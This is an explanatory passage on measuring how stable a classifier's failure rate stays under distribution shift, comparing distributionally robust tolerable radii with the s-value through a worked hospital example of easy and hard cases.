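| Highest acceptable failure rate | Largest tolerable radius | Share of hard cases at the edge of the ball | Share at which the classifier would actually reach the limit |
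|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0051 | 6.6% | 10% |
| 4% | 0.0204 | 8.1% | 15% |
| 5% | 0.0459 | 9.7% | 20% |
| 6% | 0.0816 | 11.2% | 25% |

The last column assumes that the failure rate for each kind of case stays the same. A rise to 10% hard cases falls outside the ball for the 4% limit, although the classifier's true failure rate would then be only 3%. The radius is small because the limit has to hold even under the most harmful change of that size, such as one that makes every kind of failure twice as common. Any shift within the tolerable radius therefore keeps the failure rate within the limit, and some larger shifts may too.

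The analyst should also allow for sampling error. If she replaces the observed failure rate of 2% with its 95% upper limit of 2.23%, the tolerable radius for the 4% limit falls from 0.0204 to 0.0144, which corresponds to 7.6% hard cases. More test data would narrow this gap. Namkoong and colleagues show that stability is harder to estimate when the permitted deterioration is large. This makes sense because the worst case may then depend on a few very bad cases, and a sample contains little information about those.

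They also use stability to compare designs, but the comparison depends on which changes the ball allows. The second classifier, which fails on 2.2% of both easy and hard cases, has a tolerable radius of 0.0151 for the 4% limit. This is smaller than the first classifier's 0.0204, so the second appears less stable. But no change in the mix of easy and hard cases would raise its failure rate, so it is the safer choice if the mix is the main concern.

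*The s-value* (2021) measures stability for one variable at a time. Its basic measure is exp(−D), where D is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence that changes the sign of an estimate. The result lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means a more stable conclusion. Suppose a treatment raises a health score by 1 point for 80% of patients and lowers it by 1 point for the rest. The average effect disappears when the split becomes 50–50, which gives an s-value of 0.80. If the treatment originally helps only 60%, the s-value is 0.98, because a much smaller shift would eliminate the average effect.

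The single-variable version lets that variable's distribution change but holds fixed the conditional distribution of everything else given its value. Applied to the mix of easy and hard cases, it gives the 15% in the table instead of 8.1%. The tolerable chi-square radius is then 0.21, about ten times larger. This larger radius relies on the assumption that the conditional distribution does not change.

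*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) considers stability measures more intuitive than DRO because the user does not have to fix the size of the ball in advance. The user still has to judge whether the tolerable shift is large enough, and *The s-value* notes that the threshold for calling a result stable should depend on the expected shift between settings. A hospital where the share of hard cases has stayed between 4% and 6% for years has some reason to accept a limit of 8.1%. A hospital that saw 12% last winter would have to show that only the mix of cases changes, or use a better classifier.
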